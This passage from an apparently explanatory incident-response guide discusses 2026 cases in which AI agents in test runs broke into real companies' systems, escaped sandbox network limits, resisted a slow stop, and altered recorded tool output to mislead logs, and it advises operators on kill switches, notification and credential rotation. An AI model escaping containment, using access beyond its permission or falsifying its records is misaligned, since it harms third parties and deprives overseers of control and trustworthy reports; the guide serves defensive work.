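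This was one of three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data at a company with the same name as the fictional target. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. All three happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet.

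The earliest runs date from April, and nobody noticed them for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It has since promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on vendors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

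### Would ordinary controls have been enough?

The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the July breach calls for familiar remedies: isolation, least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. The agents were fast and needed no human direction, it argues, but they used ordinary methods. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend.

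This is convincing for two of the cases. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS, and a connection test before each evaluation would have revealed Anthropic's open network. Ordinary incident response would also have shortened the July breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. Keeping testing suspended after 5 July would have prevented that attack.

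But no operator could have configured away a flaw that nobody knew about. SANS also cites benchmarks in which the strongest models solve only about 10% to 20% of exploitation tasks. OpenAI reports that its models have solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July breach, at least once over many attempts. OpenAI's figure matters more to an operator with many agents, because only one of them has to succeed.

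An incident on 20 September tests both views, because it happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that during a training run, an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to another company's public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Stopping it by hand took more than two hours, long enough for an agent like the checkout agent to make 72,000 calls.

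OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed the repair and done further attack tests. The company won't resume training the model involved. In its report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training*, OpenAI acknowledges that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient.

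A careful operator could in principle have found both the gap and the fault in the stop, but they occurred at a company with large resources and a recent reason to look for them. OpenAI observes that production systems change quickly and that several harmless-looking changes can combine into a security gap. Configuration faults are therefore also an ongoing problem, and a capable agent that is stuck on a task may search for them persistently.

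It is much less clear how often this will happen to companies that run ordinary agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is enough to rule out a one-off, but it doesn't give a rate. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but in these tests the model had been told to break into something.

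The July tests were also unusual because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without its normal safeguards, some of them for days. According to OpenAI's preliminary results from later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, still calls the breach "a major warning shot".

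Ordinary controls are worth having, but an operator's list of known routes is probably incomplete, so at least one way to stop the agent should work without that list. Withdrawing access to the model is a good candidate because it stops the agent's loop whatever route the agent has been using. The checkout agent should have its own key for the model provider, so that an engineer can revoke it without stopping other agents. Revoking the key doesn't end code that is already running elsewhere, and the agent's code could try to contact a different model. Powering off the agent's node prevents that contact if the code runs only there.

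### Acting beyond the operator's own systems

Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, acted before OpenAI, which operated the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only a week later. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

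#### Notifying the other party

If the checkout agent has contacted an unknown system, the engineer should tell that system's owner without waiting for the investigation to finish. A useful notice includes the times, source addresses, accounts involved and a way to identify any exposed credentials without sending them in full. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the connection by comparing such details and finding the same server name and outside storage account in both investigations.

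Victims may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached had not detected the activity. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

To decide whom to notify, the engineer should start from network and provider logs that the agent can't reach, because the agent may have altered its own transcript. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had altered the recorded output of a tool. These alterations were small experiments. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding.

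#### Rotating exposed secrets

Rotating a secret means issuing a new one and disabling the old one. Hugging Face rotated the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began rotating others as a precaution. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to rotate their tokens.

The engineer should cut off the agent's access to the secret store before replacing the secrets, because otherwise it can read the new ones. If each of the 956 secrets that the agents read at OpenAI took five minutes to replace by hand, one person would need about 80 hours. Operators should automate rotation in advance and begin with signing keys and administrator credentials, which can be used to create other credentials.

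If the agent found another company's credential, only the credential's owner or issuer can revoke it. The engineer should report it at once, even if there is no sign that the agent used it.

#### Asking providers to block access

A provider can often act where the operator can't. A hosting company can suspend a machine, a package registry can remove a package, and a storage service can close an account an agent has been using. The engineer should ask the provider to preserve a copy before removing anything, as evidence and to help identify other victims. OpenAI arranged for the files its agents had left in the outside storage account to be preserved and removed.

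The operator shouldn't log in to somebody else's system to clean it up, even with a credential the agent has already used. That would be another unauthorised access and could destroy evidence. The operator should involve lawyers early, since Schneier has asked why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

All this goes faster if the operator keeps a list of emergency contacts at its cloud, model and software providers, along with the proof of account ownership that each requires. Hugging Face also recommends having an open-weight model ready to run on the operator's own machines. When its team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines,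 which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.
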